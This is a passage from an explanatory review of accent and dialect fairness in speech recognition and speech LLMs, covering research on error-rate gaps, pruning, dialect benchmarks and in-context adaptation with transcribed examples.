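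The accent ratios also depend on small groups. Granite-Speech-2B has a high ratio because its error rate for Canadian accents is just 3.1%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and there are only 99 Canadian recordings. The ranking by ratio disappears when only the US and Indian groups are compared, which have 1,193 and 511 recordings. As the table shows, Granite-Speech-2B makes more errors than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on both accents, by a similar factor.

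The order of the low- and high-compression models reverses for ethnicity, and Granite-Speech-2B has the lowest ratio. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that speech patterns linked to ethnicity survive compression better than those linked to accent. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Koenecke and colleagues' finding that the racial gap in their study also came mainly from pronunciation.

Training data fits the accent ratios as well as compression does, because the model trained on the most audio has the lowest ratio and the model trained on the least has the highest. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Other results on Fair-Speech show how much training data could matter. Veliche and colleagues trained a recogniser without an LLM on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video, and its error rates were 14.2% for Black speakers and 6.3% for white speakers.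 A larger version trained on over 2 million hours, most of it transcribed by other models, reduced these to 4.9% and 4.0%. The remaining gap may be larger than it looks, since a statistical analysis that allowed for variation between speakers still put the error rate for Black speakers at about twice that for white speakers.

Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3-ASR on conversations in 16 English accents and reported an error rate of 16.1% for the 1.7B model, compared with 21.3% for Whisper large-v3. Qwen3-ASR therefore made fewer errors on accented speech overall, but the gap between accents may not be any narrower, because both figures are averages over all 16 accents.

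The effect of model size is inconsistent. The smaller Qwen3-ASR model has the same "low" compression as the larger one, but its accent ratio is 2.72, higher than Canary-Qwen's. Both its audio encoder and its LLM are smaller, so either could be responsible. The two Granite-Speech models are a better comparison because they use the same encoder. With the larger LLM, the ethnicity ratio fell from 2.53 to 2.28, but the accent ratio rose from 3.30 to 3.74.

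Greedy decoding may also have caused that rise. Of the 158 words that Granite-Speech-8B inserted into transcripts of Indian-accented speech, 111 were repetitions. Saon and colleagues used beam search and a repetition penalty, and the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one on every dataset they tested.

### Noise, silence and missing audio

Real recordings are usually noisier than test recordings, and noise can widen accent gaps. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most equal results on clean audio, but when Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, with a tenth of the power of the speech, its accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96. Part of this increase is probably chance, because the error rate for the small Canadian group fell, and noise should not make speech easier to recognise. In the larger groups, whose results are more reliable, the error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents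 and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents, so the gap between them nearly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 points.

Echo had little effect on the same model. Even the longest echo raised its overall error rate on Fair-Speech only from 4.7% to 5.0%.

Inserting a silent stretch at a random point in each recording caused more erratic failures. When the silence was a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper small's accent ratio jumped from 3.23 to 15.0, mostly because the error rate for African accents more than quadrupled. With longer silences, the ratio returned almost to normal. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that brief silence triggers invented text for particular accents. But the African group had only 51 recordings, so a few transcripts with a lot of invented text could have produced the jump.

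Silence also changed which accent had the most errors. With the longest silences, Whisper large-v3's error rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, almost entirely because of inserted words, while its rate for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%. Small changes to the audio seem to start some repetition loops and stop others. This would explain the results better than a particular difficulty with Indian accents, which silence should not have reduced. Developers could reduce the risk for every group by removing silence before transcription and checking transcripts for repetition.

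Masking 30% of the audio (blanking it out) had the opposite effect, lowering the ethnicity ratio in all nine models. Recognition did not improve for any group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall error rate, for example, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, and its results became more equal because it now made frequent errors on every group.

The best support for the compression explanation, however, comes from masking. On Fair-Speech, with 30% of the audio masked, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353 words, of which only 3% were repetitions. Canary-Qwen inserted 4,552, of which 30% were repetitions. The two Granite-Speech models inserted 7,689 and 10,187, of which about half were repetitions. Whisper small inserted 51,797. These counts come from over 26,000 recordings, so they do not depend on a small accent group. They suggest that more compressed models are more likely to get stuck repeating words when audio is missing,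 though differences in training data could again be the reason.

### Removing layers from the encoder

To find out what the encoder contributes, researchers need to change it and leave the rest of the system alone. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar did this in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (September 2026) by pruning the encoder, a common way to reduce the computation a model needs by removing parts of it. They built a speech LLM from a Whisper encoder, a projector and the language model Qwen2.5-3B, then removed the encoder's top layers two at a time. After each cut, they trained a new projector on 100 hours of English from Common Voice, keeping the encoder and the LLM frozen.

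The largest encoder has 32 layers. As the researchers removed up to eight of them, the word error rates on Fair-Speech changed as follows:

| Group | No layers removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 6 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 33.5% |
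| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 37.6% |

The first cut slightly lowered the overall error rate but raised the rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, by 0.9 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have approved the change. The increase was small, and Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once. Their statistical test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for chance differences between training runs, so the result needs repeating. With the two smaller encoders, the first cut also raised the average error rate, by 10.8 and 2.3 points, so a developer would have noticed the damage.

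The later cuts had much larger effects. By the time eight layers had been removed, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio between their error rates hardly changed, moving from 1.99 to 1.92, because errors had nearly doubled for both groups.

The same pattern appeared for accents on Common Voice. Removing eight layers raised the error rate from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and other South Asian accents and from 11.1% to 17.8% for US accents. The gap widened by 2.3 percentage points, while the ratio stayed at about 1.4. Removing later layers did not make the system fairer in this experiment, although Herron and colleagues had found that the gap between groups generally grows in an encoder's later layers.

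Kolluri and colleagues also added LoRA adapters to the language model. With the full encoder, the adapters lowered the error rate from 27.2% to 24.4% for Black speakers and from 13.7% to 11.1% for Asian speakers. The reductions were almost equal in percentage points, but the ratio of the two error rates rose from 1.99 to 2.20. With eight layers removed, the adapters helped Asian speakers more in both points and ratio, lowering their error rate by 4.3 points compared with 1.7 for Black speakers.

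Errors also arise after the encoder. Veliche and colleagues tested the same large Whisper encoder with its original decoder and found error rates of 9.5% for Black speakers and 3.7% for Asian speakers. Kolluri and colleagues' unpruned system, which uses a newly trained projector and a frozen LLM instead of that decoder, had error rates of 27.2% and 13.7%, so the gap between the two groups was more than twice as large in percentage points. The two teams prepared their data slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in error rates. The encoder's vectors evidently contained enough information for far better transcripts, but the projector and LLM failed to use it.

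## Japanese dialects: when the words differ as well as the sounds

The word for "annoying" is "taigi" in the Tsugaru dialect of northern Japan and "mendokusai" in standard Japanese. A speech LLM could recognize every sound in "taigi" correctly and still fail to identify what the speaker meant. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure by giving dialect sentences to language models as text and to speech LLMs as recordings.

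### Translation as a test of understanding

The recordings cover 20 regional dialects. Each speaker read one of two lists of standard Japanese sentences aloud in their own dialect. Each recording comes with a dialect transcript and the original standard sentence. Most dialects seem to have only one speaker, so a result for Tsugaru, for example, may reflect how one person speaks rather than the dialect as a whole.

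Mizumoto and colleagues had the models translate the sentences into English because they needed a task that both speech and text models could do, which ruled out transcription. They decided against conversation because a model can give a sensible reply to a sentence it has not understood. For example, if someone says they ate something today and names the food in dialect, "Was it good?" is a sensible reply whatever the food was.

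They scored the translations mainly with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation and runs from 0 to 1. Their measure of robustness is the score on dialect input divided by the score on standard input:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{S_{\text{dialect}}}{S_{\text{standard}}}$$

For example, Swallow, a Japanese-adapted model, scored 0.322 on standard sentences and 0.272 on dialect sentences when both were given as text. Its robustness, the dialect score divided by the standard score, was about 0.84, so it lost about 16% of its score on dialect. A value of 1 means parity, as with the max/min ratio of error rates, but here lower values are worse.

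### Dialect sentences as text and as speech

The experiment used four LLMs: Llama, which was trained mostly on English, and three models designed for Japanese (Swallow, LLM-jp and Sarashina). The researchers built the speech LLMs by connecting each LLM to the encoder of Whisper large-v3 through a projector. They trained only the projector, mostly on about 5,000 hours of Japanese television. The table gives the BLEU scores for the first list of sentences.

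| LLM | Text, standard | Text, dialect | Text ratio | Speech, standard | Speech, dialect | Speech ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.274 | 0.230 | 0.84 | 0.295 | 0.206 | 0.70 |
| LLM-jp | 0.301 | 0.258 | 0.86 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.78 |
| Sarashina | 0.319 | 0.268 | 0.84 | 0.276 | 0.209 | 0.76 |
| Swallow | 0.322 | 0.272 | 0.85 | 0.294 | 0.226 | 0.77 |

All four models did worse on dialect even when they received it as text. Swallow lost 16% of its score on text and 23% on speech, so about two-thirds of the loss occurred without any audio. On the second list, the text models lost between 19% and 28%. A better audio encoder could not recover the loss on text, because even a perfect transcript would contain words the LLM does not know. Some of that loss may instead come from transcripts that spell familiar words in unfamiliar ways, or from speakers who slightly changed the meaning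 of a sentence when they rephrased it.

LLM-jp had the highest speech ratio on both lists but also the lowest scores on dialect speech. Like the max/min ratio, the speech ratio can make a model that does badly on everything look better than it is.

Mizumoto and colleagues also compared the text and speech ratios dialect by dialect. The correlation was 0.848 with BLEU and 0.910 with BLEURT, which uses a trained model to compare meanings. They conclude that an LLM's robustness to dialect in text strongly predicts its robustness in speech. But a dialect far from standard Japanese will be hard for every model in either form, and this alone would produce a high correlation. Tsugaru and Akita, for instance, had low ratios even in text.

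The correlation is therefore more useful for predicting which dialects will be difficult than for choosing which LLM to build on. On the first list, the four LLMs rank in the same order for text and speech, but their text ratios are almost equal. On the second, LLM-jp ranks third for text and first for speech.

The speech ratios have a further weakness that the text ratios do not share. The collection has no recordings of the standard sentences, so the researchers generated them with a synthetic voice and compared human dialect speech with artificial standard speech. Some dialects had speech ratios well above 1, which would mean that the model understood them better than standard Japanese. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute these high ratios to the synthetic voice.

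### Training on dialect speech

In a second experiment, the researchers added about 2,500 dialect recordings to the training data, again training only the projector. They trained on recordings from one list and tested on the other, so no test sentence appeared in training. Robustness improved for most dialects. They plot the result for each dialect but give no average, so the typical gain is unclear.

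Small changes in the standard score can also move the ratio a lot. With the dialect recordings, scores on standard speech shifted by up to about 0.02 in either direction. If Swallow's standard score fell by 0.02 and its dialect score stayed the same, its ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.82. Falling standard scores cannot explain the general improvement, however, because standard scores rose slightly on average.

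The two lists mostly cover different dialects, so the training data often lacked the dialect being tested and sometimes its neighbours too. The benefit seems to have carried over from one dialect to another, although Yong and colleagues found little benefit of this kind when they added a few English accents to a training set. But the added Japanese recordings came from the same collection as the dialect test recordings, so the models may have learned to handle that collection's microphones and speaking style. This would have helped less with the synthetic standard speech, so the ratio would have risen. Adding standard sentences read by the same speakers would show how much of the gain came from dialect.

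The third experiment fine-tuned Whisper's encoder as well. Robustness again rose for most dialects, and most of all for some with the lowest ratios, including Tsugaru. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that Whisper's encoder does not handle Japanese dialects well enough without fine-tuning. They again give no average. They also trained these models for twice as many steps, so the longer training could explain part of the gain.

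Neither experiment trained the LLM, although the text results suggest that it causes much of the loss. The obvious next step would be to train it on dialect text, which needs no recordings.

### Should a transcript use dialect or standard spelling?

In any test of dialect transcription, a transcript can keep the speaker's dialect or put it into the standard language, and its WER depends on which of these the reference uses. Translation into English avoids this problem.

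Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, show how much this matters. They collected four hours of children's stories read in the dialects of seven regions of Bavaria, and a native speaker transcribed every sentence in both dialect and Standard German. One sentence mentions Mathilda's coin:

| Version | Text |
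|---|---|
| Dialect reference | da Mathilda ihr Geldstück |
| Standard reference | Mathildas Geldstück |
| Whisper large-v3 | der Mathilda ihr Geldstück |

Whisper kept the dialect construction, literally "the Mathilda her coin", which is acceptable in informal German. Its output had one error when scored against the four-word dialect reference (25% WER) and three when scored against the two-word standard reference (150% WER).

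Across the whole dataset, the two sets of references differ by 57% at the word level. Scoring a flawless dialect transcript against Standard German would therefore count more than half its words as errors.

A recogniser's design affects whether it writes the dialect or the standard form. Whisper's transcripts were nearly always closer to the standard references, while those of CTC models, which have no language model, were closer to the dialect ones. The larger of two CTC models got 26% of characters wrong against the dialect references and 33% against the standard ones. A test with standard references therefore somewhat favours systems with a language model, though Whisper large-v3 was the most accurate against either reference.

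Scoring against the standard language accounts for only part of the gap. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 31% when transcribing dialect speech into Standard German, compared with 9% for Standard German speech. Blaschke and colleagues checked a sample of its transcripts by hand. Where the dialect had a different word order, 82% of the affected words were acceptable alternatives that the WER counted as errors. But where the speaker used a dialect word, 63% were real mistakes. As in the Japanese experiment, vocabulary was a real obstacle, while some apparent grammar errors came from the scoring.

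Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, reports a similar effect for a system that writes Swiss German speech as Standard German. Its WER fell from 25.6% to 13.8% once Akeret stopped counting valid differences in tense, word order and spelling as errors. Differences in script can be even more misleading. In *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026), the recogniser wrote Kurdish in Arabic script while the reference was in Latin script, so no words matched and the WER was 111.7%.

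One remedy is to have an LLM rewrite each transcript in the style of the reference before scoring it. *mu-bench* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges that the rewriting can hide real errors. Scoring against both a dialect and a standard reference is safer, but someone has to write both.

The choice also affects how to judge adaptation. Training a model on dialect recordings with standard transcripts could lower its WER simply by teaching it the preferred spelling and phrasing. Examples in the prompt could do the same, including those that researchers retrieve for Chinese dialects or take from the same speaker for Mandarin accents.

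### Six Chinese dialects and six English accents

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tested commercial and open systems on a much larger scale. The benchmark includes ten hours of speech for each of six Chinese dialects and six English accents, most of it spontaneous speech from YouTube. The Chinese dialects differ so much that many linguists call them separate languages.

The table gives character error rates for the dialects. The "lowest" and "highest" columns cover all 17 systems.

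| Dialect | Lowest | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue (Cantonese) | 6.1% | 7.1% | 39.8% | 95.4% |
| Wu | 17.0% | 24.2% | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Xiang | 19.9% | 25.0% | 60.6% | 116.0% |
| Jin | 22.8% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 80.2% |
| Min | 27.7% | 57.0% | 69.1% | 94.7% |
| Gan | 43.2% | 49.5% | 66.1% | 83.7% |

FunASR-Realtime had the lowest error rate for all six dialects. It comes from Alibaba, where several of the benchmark's creators work. It still made far more errors on most of the dialects than on the benchmark's Chinese recordings about specialist subjects, presumably in Mandarin, where it got only 1.4% to 9.1% of characters wrong. The highest error rate was 116%, for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on Xiang.

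Cantonese is the exception, with an error rate in the same range as that of the specialist recordings. It has a well-established written form, which gives systems a clearer target. Also, Tu and colleagues took the Cantonese and Wu recordings from existing datasets, so some systems may have trained on related material.

The scoring problem also affects the ranking of dialects. The references for Min are Mandarin translations, while those for the other five dialects follow the pronunciation. A system that writes dialect speech as Mandarin therefore gets credit on Min but loses points on Gan. This could partly explain why FunASR-Realtime and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B are so far apart on Min and fairly close on Gan. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some dialect words have several reasonable spellings and that the character error rate cannot fully measure whether a system understood them.

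English accents raise fewer questions of spelling. Here the figures are word error rates, and the "lowest" and "highest" columns cover 15 systems.

| Accent | Lowest | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 33.0% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 10.8% | 13.7% | 44.7% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 12.4% | 14.0% | 44.2% |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 14.6% | 17.3% | 66.1% |
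| Japanese | 15.3% | 21.5% | 17.6% | 72.1% |
| Scottish | 23.7% | 24.3% | 27.2% | 54.2% |

Scottish English was the hardest accent for the best systems, although most Scots are native speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors than Whisper large-v3 on five of the six accents, but its error rate for Scottish English was still 3.45 times its rate for Indian English, compared with 3.44 times for Whisper. The benchmark has no standard-accent recordings, so it cannot show how far each accent is from the standard. As a rough guide, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates of 5.0% to 9.1% on the English recordings about specialist subjects, and its error rate for Indian English falls within that range.

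Whisper large-v3's 7.9% error rate for Indian English is also much lower than the 19.0% that Ginjala and colleagues measured on Common Voice. The speakers, recordings and settings all differ, but the lower figure is consistent with the view that a few runaway transcripts inflated the higher one. The gap also shows that a single error rate is weak evidence of how well a model handles an accent. The *GigaSpeechBench* recordings vary in topic and sound quality as well as accent, so some of the difference between Scottish and Indian English may come from the researchers' choice of videos.

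### What Gemini's regional voices change

In November 2026, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 regional voices for Google's assistant to speak in and invited users to choose a "local dialect". According to *Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026), the voices cover seven language variants, including Indian English, Hindi and Korean, and the British options include Geordie, Scouse and Scottish. Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, which are mostly features of accent rather than of dialect vocabulary or grammar. Neither article mentions any improvement in understanding users who speak this way.

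Google makes its claims about understanding for a different product, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. According to 9to5Google, the company says this product transcribes over 85 languages and handles regional accents and "diverse dialects". The accompanying accuracy figure is an average WER of 2.6% for recorded audio, with no separate results for any accent or dialect. The older Gemini 3.0 Flash had an error rate of 34.4% on Scottish English in Tu and colleagues' test, and without a separate figure, Scottish users can't tell whether the newer system understands them any better.

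## Twelve transcribed examples in the prompt

People usually find an unfamiliar accent easier to follow once they have heard it for a while. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested whether a speech LLM can adapt similarly through in-context learning, using transcribed recordings in its prompt. With twelve examples, about 50 seconds of audio, the average word error rate fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, a relative reduction of 19.7%. The researchers concluded that this method, which needs no training on accented speech, could make speech recognition more equitable, but their results only partly support this.

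### How people adapt to an accent

Listeners can learn a foreign accent because it differs from their own in systematic ways. *Perceptual Adaptation to Foreign-Accented English* (Bradlow, Bent and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of Spanish speakers learning English, who often say "especial" for "special" because no Spanish word begins with "sp". A listener who notices this pattern in one word can apply it to others.

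In their experiments, native English speakers spent two one-hour sessions writing down recorded sentences, then took one test with a Chinese-accented speaker and another with a Slovakian-accented speaker. Practice with the Chinese-accented test speaker helped, but practice with one other Chinese-accented speaker did not. Practice with five other Chinese-accented speakers helped listeners understand the Chinese-accented test speaker but not the Slovakian-accented one. Practice with five speakers of different accents helped on both tests.

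Later research supports only some of this. In *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, Aoki and Zellou (2025) write that practice reliably helps listeners understand the speaker they practiced with, but helps less consistently with new speakers. In two large replication experiments they discuss, practice with a single speaker was enough to help with a new one, and additional speakers made little difference. The choice of speaker can also matter. In *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, practice with one speaker helped listeners understand three others, but practice with any of those three did not help with the first.

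Human listeners can adapt to an accent quickly. *From first encounters to longitudinal exposure* cites experiments in which native English listeners became quicker and more accurate with Spanish- or Mandarin-accented speech within 18 sentences. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners improved most over the first ten trials and then levelled off. They improved about as much with a native accent, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task.

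### The prompt, step by step

Roll and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, a speech LLM that accepts several recordings in one prompt. They arranged the prompt like a conversation:

1. An instruction explains that the model will receive a number of transcribed recordings of a non-native English speaker, then a new recording from the same speaker or a different one.
2. A reply that the researchers wrote in advance, in the model's role, confirms the task.
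3. The examples follow one at a time. Each has a recording in the user's role and its correct transcript in the model's role.
4. The new recording comes last, and the model continues the pattern by writing a transcript.

Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026), in *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*, write this format as

$$y = \text{Dec}([\text{Enc}(x_1); y_1; \ldots; \text{Enc}(x_k); y_k; \text{Enc}(x)])$$

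where each *x* with a number is an example recording, the matching *y* is its transcript, Enc is the audio encoder and Dec is the language model. The last *x* is the new recording, and the semicolons join everything into one sequence. By the time the model reaches the new recording, it has already processed *k* pairs that link the speaker's sounds to the right words.

The tests used 15 speakers from CMU ARCTIC, 14 from L2-ARCTIC and seven from the Hispanic-English Corpus, which contains recordings of Spanish speakers living in the United States. All the speech was read aloud. For each test recording, Roll and colleagues drew examples at random from the same speaker or from another speaker in the same accent group. They left out any example with the same text as the test recording.

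### Error rates with 0 to 12 examples

| Group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CMU ARCTIC, all** | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| US | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Indian | 3.2% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| **L2-ARCTIC, all** | 6.5% | 10.5% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Hindi | 4.0% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Korean | 4.2% | 8.5% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
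| Mandarin | 7.4% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Spanish | 6.5% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Vietnamese | 11.3% | 17.2% | 13.1% | 10.8% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| **Hispanic-English Corpus** | 12.7% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

A single example made recognition worse for every first-language group in L2-ARCTIC and for the Indian-accented speakers in CMU ARCTIC. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model first had to adjust to the format, because nobody had trained it to transcribe from examples. By the fourth example, error rates for most groups were at or below their starting levels.

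The Korean group's error rate was much less stable. It was about 15% with two, four or five examples, but 4.5% with three and 4.3% with six. The group has just two speakers, so a few transcripts full of repeated or copied words could have caused these jumps.

Roll and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at around six to ten examples, and that 25 to 30 seconds of transcribed audio provided most of it. They compare this curve to the rapid early learning of human listeners. However, a limit of the model could produce the same curve. Phi-4's developers trained it to transcribe recordings of up to 30 seconds. When Meng and colleagues inserted silence between an example and the new recording, Phi-4 could no longer use the example once the silence became too long. They joined all the audio into one recording, so the limit may differ when the recordings are separate.

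### Does the accent gap narrow?

Roll and colleagues write that the gains for less well-served accents "help narrow the performance gap" with US English. To check this, the next table shows the gap in error rates for four pairs of groups, both as a difference in percentage points and as a ratio. The last pair excludes one unusual speaker.

| Groups compared | Gap, no examples | Gap, 12 examples | Ratio, no examples | Ratio, 12 examples |
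|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian and US (both CMU ARCTIC) | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| L2-ARCTIC and CMU ARCTIC | 4.0 points | 4.6 points | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Vietnamese (L2-ARCTIC) and US (CMU ARCTIC) | 9.3 points | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Hispanic-English Corpus and CMU ARCTIC | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The claim holds within CMU ARCTIC, where Indian-accented speakers gained more than US speakers and the gap narrowed on both measures. But the gap between L2-ARCTIC and CMU ARCTIC grew on both. The second comparison matters more because it covers more of the speakers for whom the model performs poorly, and because the two corpora share sentences, which makes vocabulary an unlikely cause of the gap.

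Even the Indian result may not carry over to other recordings. Hindi speakers in L2-ARCTIC started from a similar error rate, 4.0%, but improved by only half a point. Some of the gain in CMU ARCTIC could also come from the model picking up spelling and number conventions from the example transcripts. Roll and colleagues removed capital letters and punctuation before scoring, but did not unify numbers or spelling variants.

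The unusual speaker in the Hispanic-English Corpus had an error rate of 63.9% with no examples and 41.0% with twelve. The average for the other six speakers fell from 4.2% to 4.0%. Roll and colleagues point out this outlier, but it also affects their main result, because that one speaker accounts for more than half of the total improvement across all 36 speakers. Without that speaker, the average error rate falls from 4.4% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of about 13% instead of 19.7%.

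The improvement was still widespread, since 31 of the 36 speakers had lower error rates with twelve examples than with none. Mandarin speakers were the only group whose error rate rose, from 7.4% to 7.7%. Roll and colleagues attribute this rise to noise, which is reasonable for so small a group, but twelve examples brought these speakers no measurable benefit.

The largest gap in the paper was in the Speech Accent Archive, where Phi-4 had an error rate of 1.2% for native speakers and 11.4% for non-native speakers. The researchers could not try to reduce it with transcribed examples because all the speakers read the same paragraph, so any example transcript would have contained the answer.

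### Examples from the same speaker or another one

If the model learns an accent, examples from a different speaker with that accent should help too. If it learns one person's voice and habits, they should help less. The results depended on the number of examples:

| Number of examples | Same speaker | Different speaker, same accent group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 4–6 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
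| 7–9 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 10–12 | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Roll and colleagues propose that the model adapts first to the individual and then, with more examples, to the accent. The evidence for two stages is weak because it comes from a single row of the table. That row includes two of the points where the Korean error rate jumped to about 15%. If most of those failures happened with another speaker's examples, they could explain much of the difference.

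Meng and colleagues provide better evidence that the speaker matters. On L2-ARCTIC, four random examples from the same speaker lowered the error rate in all six models they tested, but random examples from other speakers did not help. They did not match the other speakers by accent, though, so the benefit could come from the familiar voice, the familiar accent, or both. If examples from another speaker with the same accent work equally well, a developer could prepare one set for each accent, and users would not have to record their own.

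### Wording and layout

Small changes to the prompt affected error rates as much as the examples did. With no examples, telling Phi-4 that the speaker was a non-native English speaker lowered error rates by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, even for native speakers. With examples, putting the word "Transcription:" before each transcript lowered the error rate by up to 0.9 points on L2-ARCTIC and 0.6 on the Hispanic-English Corpus, but made almost no difference on CMU ARCTIC. Twelve examples lowered the error rate for L2-ARCTIC speakers by only 0.3 points.

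The instruction before the examples always mentions a non-native speaker, so some of the improvement over a plain request to transcribe could come from that phrase. The phrase helped most for the groups whose speech was transcribed less accurately, so better wording alone might narrow the gap.

Meng and colleagues also used Roll and colleagues' instruction and found that Phi-4 and another speech LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni, adapted much less without it. They then tried a layout that depends less on wording. All the recordings come first, ending with the new one, and all the example transcripts come after. The input then resembles one long recording with a transcript that stops before the last sentence, which the model only has to complete. The table compares the two layouts on L2-ARCTIC, with four random examples from the same speaker.

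| Model | No examples | All recordings first | Recordings and transcripts alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 7.8% | 6.7% | – |
| Canary | 6.8% | 6.1% | – |
| Canary-Qwen | 6.7% | 6.2% | No benefit |
| Qwen3-ASR | 6.0% | 5.6% | No benefit |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.4% |

Whisper and Canary have no pretrained LLM but gained about as much as the models that have one, so learning from examples does not depend on an LLM. Choosing examples worded similarly to the new sentence lowered error rates further. Meng and colleagues report only averages over all L2-ARCTIC speakers, so it is unclear which accents benefited.

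The alternating layout was less reliable outside read speech. On meeting recordings, Phi-4 copied so much text from the example transcripts that its output became useless, although Qwen2.5-Omni still improved.

Training models to use examples in a prompt may reduce such failures. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *FSA-GRPO* that most audio LLMs have not been explicitly trained to do this. They trained a model on 2,000 English recordings, mostly rewarding accurate transcripts, with a smaller reward for text close in meaning to the most relevant example. They report 53.9% fewer errors on children's speech, although the training included no recordings of children. They did not test English accents separately.

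### Training a model to use earlier speech

A voice assistant already has recordings of its user from earlier in the conversation. In *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (September 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni to use these recordings. They kept the audio encoder frozen and added LoRA adapters to the language model.

They tested the method on KeSpeech, which covers standard Mandarin and eight regional accents, and on Cantonese recordings from Common Voice. Neither collection contains conversations, so they paired each test recording with another from the same speaker. Along with each test recording, the model received the other recording, its correct transcript, both or neither. The table shows character error rates.

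| Earlier material | Mandarin, before training | Mandarin, after | Cantonese, before training | Cantonese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.60% | 4.51% | 4.59% | 4.89% |
| Transcript only | 6.88% | 4.40% | 5.10% | 4.14% |
| Recording only | 6.42% | 4.19% | 4.95% | 3.83% |
| Both | 6.30% | 4.17% | 4.79% | 3.74% |

Before training, all three kinds of earlier material made Cantonese recognition worse, much as a single example had for most groups in the Phi-4 experiment. After training, all three improved recognition in both collections.

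For Mandarin, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on KeSpeech, which lowered the error rate by about two points. Adding the earlier recording and transcript lowered it by another third of a point. They made more difference for Cantonese, where training without them slightly raised the error rate.

About two-thirds of the improvement on Cantonese came from the transcript alone. A transcript doesn't show pronunciation, so the model was probably learning wording or how Cantonese is written in the collection. Adding the recording lowered the error rate from 4.14% to 3.74%, which is better evidence that the model adapted to how the person speaks.

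Li and colleagues report a single result for all the KeSpeech accents, including standard Mandarin. The system makes fewer errors overall, but speakers of the standard accent could have gained as much as other speakers, or more.

### Languages the model has never learned

An unfamiliar language is a harder test of how much a model can learn from a prompt than an unfamiliar accent, because the words are new as well as the sounds. In *Multimodal In-context Learning for ASR of Low-resource Languages* (January 2026), Li and Niehues tested Phi-4 and Qwen3-Omni on Khinalug, Kichwa and Mboshi, three endangered languages that the models had probably never encountered.

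The examples made the correct transcripts look much more likely to the models. For Khinalug, Qwen3-Omni's perplexity on the correct text fell from 58 with no examples to 13 with three and 8 with 25. But when the models had to write the transcripts themselves, the results were unusable:

| Language | Phi-4, no examples | Phi-4, with examples | Qwen3-Omni, no examples | Qwen3-Omni, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
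| Khinalug | 138.6% | 127.6% | 108.8% | 532.4% |
| Kichwa | 143.7% | 170.0% | 113.7% | 165.0% |
| Mboshi | 117.8% | 144.9% | 104.2% | 112.9% |

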